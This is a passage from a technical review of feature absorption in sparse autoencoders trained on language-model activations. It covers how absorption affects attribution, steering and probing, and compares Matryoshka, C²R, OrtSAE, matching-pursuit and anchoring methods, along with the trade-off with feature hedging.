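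An experiment on artificial data could measure how much absorption lowers recall. It would train the same SAE on two data sets, one with parent-child pairs and one in which the same features occur equally often but independently, and compare the recall of the parent latents. *SynthSAEBench* already scores each latent's precision and recall against the known feature it matches best.

### Tracing a behaviour to its causes

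To find which latents cause an answer, researchers often compare a prompt with an altered version that should lead to a different answer. They score each latent by how much its activation changes between the two prompts and how sensitive the answer is to that change. A latent that is inactive on both prompts scores zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used 26 Gemma Scope SAEs with about 426,000 latents in total, and only 10,700 to 31,100 of them had a non-zero score per example.

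Suppose the original prompt asks for the first letter of "short" and the altered one asks for the first letter of "dog". Latent 6510 doesn't activate on "short", and presumably doesn't on "dog" either, so it scores zero, while latent 1085 scores high. These scores are correct for that prompt, since latent 1085 does supply the letter, but they can mislead someone who generalises from them. If 7 out of 20 S-words each have their own absorbing latent, the parent latent matters on 13 prompts and each absorbing latent matters on one. Someone who keeps only latents that matter on several prompts will keep just the parent, which explains 13 of the 20 answers. Chanin and colleagues raise a similar concern, that describing a behaviour may take far more latents than people expect, but they didn't measure how much of the behaviour would be missed.

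Absorption can also make a feature seem to change when it hasn't. If we replace "short" with an S-word on which latent 6510 fires, latent 1085 switches off and latent 6510 switches on. Someone relying on the labels would think "starts with S" had appeared, though both words start with S.

Absorption can similarly mislead someone studying connections between layers. Suppose a later layer's SAE has absorbed "starts with S" into its "short" latent, and we remove only the meaning of "short" from an earlier layer. The later activation changes from p + c to p, so the "short" latent switches off and the "starts with S" latent switches on. The amount of p never changed, but it looks as if "short" had been suppressing "starts with S".

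A graph that includes only active latents wouldn't predict the second latent's appearance. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) recommends that researchers using TopK SAEs estimate how an intervention changes every later latent's score, then select the active latents again. This predicts the latents' strengths after an intervention far better. It would help with absorbed parents, but also with any other latent near the cut-off, so the improvement doesn't show how common absorption is in these graphs.

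### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations, usually by adding a latent's decoder direction to them. In the two-feature example, absorption affects only some interventions. The table shows what each intervention does to the activation for "short", which is p + c.

| Intervention | Intended change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Add the parent latent's direction | Add p | Add p |
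| Set the parent latent to zero | Remove p | None |
| Add the absorbing latent's direction | Add c | Add p + c |
| Set the absorbing latent to zero | Remove c | Remove p + c |

So absorption needn't interfere with strengthening a general concept, but it can keep someone from fully removing one. This could matter when people pick out latents by their labels and remove their influence from a classifier, a use that Marks favours. Marks and colleagues did this to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender. If a latent labelled "actress" had absorbed part of a gender direction, removing only the latents labelled as gender would leave that part in place.

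*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that steering with one latent is rarely clean, and tests whether properties such as decoder geometry and co-activation can predict the side effects. Screening latents in advance made steering cleaner on new text, but which kind of side effect it reduced depended on the model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the arrangement of decoder directions predicts how strongly a latent must be pushed to change a model's refusals. In its main illustration, a latent with many close neighbours needed a much smaller push than an isolated one. Absorption brings decoder directions closer together, so it could contribute to such crowding, but related concepts may have similar directions anyway.

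Even without absorption, steering may have a weak effect simply because the person chose the latent by the text that activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that match the input from latents that predictably affect the output. The second kind steered Gemma 2 models much better, while the first kind did poorly even when their labels seemed relevant.

### Describing what a model represents

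If someone wants to know what a model represents on a particular input, an absorbed parent misleads them only if they take its inactivity to mean that the model doesn't represent the feature. A list of all the active latents is better, because on "short" it includes latent 1085. A reader can infer the first letter from that latent's label, but the inference relies on English spelling and would be just as valid if the model didn't represent the letter at all. To find out whether it does, the reader has to add up the active latents' contributions along the "starts with S" direction.

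Lossless absorption doesn't change that sum, so it does no harm when people replace an activation with its reconstruction or train a classifier on the reconstruction. A classifier that uses every latent can also learn to give weight to the absorbing ones, but it needs labelled examples of the absorbed subtypes.

Looking for unexpected patterns in data is also fairly safe from absorption, because it relies on latents that fire and often needs only a partial count. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without recognising harm. If absorption had stopped the latent from firing on 35% of the questions, it would still have fired on hundreds of harmless prompts and almost no harmful ones.

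## What is lost when absorption is reduced?

If absorption is the most efficient way to code a hierarchy, an SAE that avoids it should reconstruct activations less accurately or need more active latents. Tang and colleagues argue that absorption is a training failure, in which case avoiding it should do little harm and might even improve reconstruction. Several methods now reduce absorption, so we can test these predictions. The best-known, the Matryoshka SAE, reconstructs slightly worse than an ordinary SAE but does better on several tasks that rely on individual latents.

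### How nested dictionaries protect general latents

Bussmann and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka SAE has one encoder and one decoder, but training measures its reconstruction error several times, each time with more of the dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, they used 65,536 latents in five levels. A training step works as follows:

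1. The encoder computes the strengths of all the latents, and the BatchTopK rule keeps the strongest ones across the batch.
2. The decoder reconstructs each activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, which gives the first squared error.
3. The decoder does the same with the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and finally with all 65,536.
4. Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the five errors.

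The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while more than half affect only the last. Training therefore tends to put widely useful concepts first and specific ones later.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the parent p occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with its child c on another 5%, as in the earlier toy data, and the inner level contains only the parent latent. (This calculation isn't from the paper.) If the parent latent fires on p + c, the inner level misses only c, and its average squared error is 0.05. If absorption stops the parent latent from firing there, the inner level misses both features and the error doubles to 0.10. In the four-feature experiment, absorption lowered the loss by less than a millionth, so the extra 0.05 would easily outweigh that reduction.

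This protection requires the parent and child latents to be in different levels. If both are among the first 2,048, the child latent can supply the parent's direction at every level, and absorption saves as much as it does in an ordinary SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female words still fired on the name.

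On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width, trained on the same data with the same settings. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the BatchTopK SAE explained 72%, so the Matryoshka SAE's error was about 7% larger. It also took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0s, the model's next-token loss was about the same when it ran on reconstructions from either design.

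They also tried variants between the two designs. Giving the smaller levels less weight brought next-token loss close to that of BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. Using three levels instead of five had a similar effect. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further but made next-token loss much worse. These results suggest a real trade-off between absorption and next-token loss, although the variants were trained on less than half as much data as the main SAEs, and the gap in next-token loss shrinks with more training.

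*Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, uses an added Matryoshka loss.

### Penalising latents that overlap

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, try to reduce absorption without nested levels. They agree that L1 and TopK favour absorption because both measure sparsity on one input at a time. Their method therefore adds a penalty that depends on a whole batch. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction, then multiplies two quantities:

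- the squared cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative;
- the sum of the two latents' overall activity, where a latent's activity is the square root of its summed squared strengths across the batch.

In the two-feature example, separate latents have perpendicular decoder directions, so the penalty is zero. With absorption, the two directions are 45 degrees apart, so their squared cosine is 0.5 and the penalty is positive.

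Jin and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee based on the second quantity, but activity alone discourages absorption only above a threshold, which depends on how active the parent is without the child. The threshold is about 10% absorption with the median ratio they measured in a language model, and a third in the toy data above. Below the threshold, the activity term slightly favours more absorption, so the method needs the cosine term to remove the rest.

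The table compares four designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. OrtSAE, the third, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of the latents' activity. The KL score measures how well the model's next-token predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change, and 0 means they are as far off as when the activation is set to zero.

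| Design | Absorption | Decoder similarity | KL score | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 | 0.035 | 0.0045 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 | 0.117 | 0.0370 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 | 0.086 | 0.0061 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 | 0.105 | 0.0226 |

The first three measures are averages over five training runs. The last two test whether switching off a few latents can change one concept. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned an accidental link, such as one between profession and gender, and measures how well switching off latents removes that link. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class without harming the others. Higher scores are better on both.

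C²R removes about two-thirds of the absorption with no loss in KL score. Matryoshka removes about four-fifths and lowers the KL score by 0.0024, a small difference but larger than the variation between runs. The effect varies across settings. At layer 20 of the same model, the Matryoshka SAE had a slightly higher KL score than BatchTopK, and on Llama-3-8B it was only 0.0007 lower.

Stronger C²R penalties eventually lower the KL score. At the chosen weight of 5, one SAE had an absorption score of 0.059 and a KL score of 0.9629. Doubling the weight lowered absorption only to 0.043, while the KL score fell to 0.9521. At least with this method, it seems possible to remove most of the absorption with little loss in KL score, but removing the rest reduces the score much more.

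Among the four designs, the lower the absorption, the better the score on both intervention tests. Decoder similarity predicts the results less well, since Matryoshka scores best on both tests even though its decoder directions are more similar than those of OrtSAE or C²R. Four designs are too few to establish a cause. A plain TopK SAE also partly breaks the pattern, with more absorption (0.268) than BatchTopK but a slightly higher SCR score (0.048).

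Automated interpretability scores, by contrast, hardly differed. BatchTopK and Matryoshka both averaged 0.931, despite a fivefold difference in absorption. We would expect this if labels come from text on which a latent fires.

Another design, *SoftSAE* (2026), adapts the number of active latents to each input. On Gemma 2 2B, it performs about as well as Matryoshka, with slightly better reconstruction at similar sparsity.

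### Matching pursuit and feature anchoring

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) replaces the SAE's encoder with matching pursuit, a step-by-step search. The SAE picks the latent whose decoder direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. A child latent can then fire for the part of the activation that its parent doesn't explain.

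In a test on artificial data with 20 features, including three parents with three children each, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept the hierarchy, but their sibling latents pointed partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, as long as features at the same level didn't overlap too much.

The search doesn't rule out absorption, though. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for p and another for p + c. Given p + c, the search picks the combined latent first, which leaves no residual. Given p alone, it picks the latent for p. If only one step is allowed, this dictionary reconstructs both inputs exactly, while one with separate latents for p and c can't. The good result on artificial data may therefore depend on having enough steps for every feature present.

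On four vision models, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance than the other designs at the same sparsity. Avoiding absorption might explain the better reconstruction, though Costa and colleagues' main experiments don't include absorption rates for language models. *SynthSAEBench* gives a less favourable explanation. On its artificial data, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed well by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the features themselves. It also reports that they reconstruct language-model activations well but score poorly on SAEBench.

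Tang and colleagues think training gets stuck, so they propose feature anchoring. Researchers choose a direction for each known concept and assign a latent to it, and an extra penalty keeps that latent's encoder and decoder directions close to the chosen one. For an anchored parent, this works much like tying the weights in toy models.

On their artificial benchmark, a BatchTopK SAE recovered 89.4% of the features with anchoring, up from 84.8% without it, while L0 fell from 65 to 60. For a Matryoshka SAE, recovery rose from 83.7% to 87.3%. But the benchmark's features occur independently, so it has no hierarchies in which absorption could happen.

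They also anchored 30 latents to the average embeddings of ImageNet classes in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. Recovery of the class averages rose from zero to about 24%. Some of this gain may come from similar classes having similar averages, since one anchored latent can count as recovering several of them. Tang and colleagues don't report absorption or reconstruction error for anchored SAEs on a language model, so we can't yet use anchoring to judge what is lost when absorption is removed. Anchoring also requires known directions or labels, which may be unavailable for the concepts people most want to find.

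### Why less absorption can mean more hedging

The absorption score doesn't detect feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in correlated features that have no latent of their own. Hedging gets worse as SAEs get narrower, and the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues argue in their paper on hedging that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

The next table compares three codes for the two-feature example, in an SAE whose inner level has one latent. The hedged code uses the direction that minimizes the inner level's error.

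| Code | Inner-level error | Full-SAE error | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | 0.100 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Separate | 0.050 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Hedged | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.30 |

The hedged latent points mostly along p, with a component along c about 0.24 times as large, close to the mixture in Chanin and colleagues' single-latent experiment. Hedging reduces the inner error by about a quarter, so the same pressure that keeps the parent latent from staying off when the child feature is present also makes it include some of the child's direction.

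The full SAE's loss pushes the other way. Because the child has its own latent, including c in the parent latent doesn't improve reconstruction, and it makes reconstruction less accurate when p occurs alone. The parent latent's final direction depends on how heavily each level is weighted in training.

Hedging also happens between correlated features that don't form a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together and the SAE has a latent for only one of them, that latent includes a negative component of the other, and a higher sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this. A high enough penalty can prevent hedging when the features tend to occur together but can also occur apart, because a latent that mixed them would fire more often.

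To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction unchanged.

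Chanin and colleagues found far more hedging in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, though some remained even at 65,536. When they added a single latent to one SAE, it came to represent CSS files linked from web pages, and the existing latent that changed most was the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. The innermost level in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma SAEs has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe. However, Chanin and colleagues measured ordinary SAEs, not the levels of a Matryoshka SAE, where the outer levels also restrain hedging.

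Hedging may explain the sibling distortion that Costa and colleagues saw. Suppose a parent always occurs with exactly one of three equally common children. The best single inner latent writes the parent plus a third of each child. When the first child is present, its latent has to correct this by adding two-thirds of that child and subtracting a third of each sibling. The three child latents then have cosines of −0.5 with each other, even though the children's true directions are perpendicular. Hedging would also violate an assumption behind the lower merging threshold that Zhang and colleagues derive for Matryoshka SAEs, which is that the innermost latent aligns with the parent alone.

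A variant tested by Bussmann and colleagues may show the trade-off in a language model. They stopped the errors of the larger levels from influencing the smaller ones, which removes the main restraint on hedging. At low L0, absorption fell further, but next-token loss, probing and SCR worsened.

### Balancing the two problems

Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive amount, so the two can cancel. Chanin and colleagues therefore propose a "balance" Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies each level's loss by a weight β. This is a standard Matryoshka SAE when β is 1 at every level, and an ordinary SAE when β is 0 at every level except the outermost.

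In a toy example with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best weight, about 0.17, the parent latent still hedged the most common child slightly, and the rarest child still absorbed a little of the parent. Chanin and colleagues suggest that separate weights for individual latents might work better.

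They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 latents, an L0 of 40 and five levels, the smallest with 128 latents. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. Across ten training runs per setting, a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of only 0.32, did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on TPP, feature splitting and probing with a single latent. The absorption score remained good.

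SCR was an exception, with better scores at higher multiples. Chanin and colleagues can't fully explain why it differs from TPP, which is meant to measure much the same thing. The best balance may therefore depend on the task.

Reducing absorption seems worth some feature hedging, even without balancing. *SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents for data with 16,384 features, so every design leaves many features without their own latents. Matryoshka SAEs still matched the true features best, in direction and in when their latents fired, despite explaining less variance than other designs. Their advantage shrank at low L0, apparently because many of their latents never fired.

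### What the price shows

We can use artificial data to test directly whether training gets stuck in absorption. Chanin and colleagues started their four-latent SAEs at the correct dictionary. With no weight on the inner level, training moved away from that dictionary and produced absorption. The absorption therefore arose because the objective favours a different code, not because training failed to find the correct one.

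The evidence from language models is less direct. Matryoshka SAEs have 7% larger error, as we would expect if absorption were efficient under the objective. But nested training also adds hedging and discourages latents for combinations of features, so some of the extra error may come from those changes.

C²R appears to support the opposite view, since it removes most of the absorption without lowering the KL score. However, the KL score measures how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions, while ordinary SAE training minimises squared error in the activations. A code could have a larger squared error and still preserve predictions equally well. To test this, one could train an SAE with the C²R penalty, then remove the penalty and continue training. If absorption returned as squared error fell, absorption would be the more efficient code. If absorption stayed low and squared error was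 no worse than in an ordinary SAE, that would favour the training-failure account.

A dictionary's score on the objective is a poor guide to its usefulness. Matryoshka SAEs have better SCR and TPP scores despite a larger error, and matching-pursuit SAEs have poor SAEBench scores despite a smaller one. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs doesn't extend to every task. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in their classifiers, and Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello.

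Part of the reason may be that squared error weights each direction by how much it varies in the activations, not by whether later layers use it. An SAE can lower its error by using an active latent for a large direction that hardly affects the model's output instead of a small one that the output depends on. This may also be partly why Matryoshka SAEs can explain less variance than BatchTopK SAEs with little or no loss in next-token prediction.
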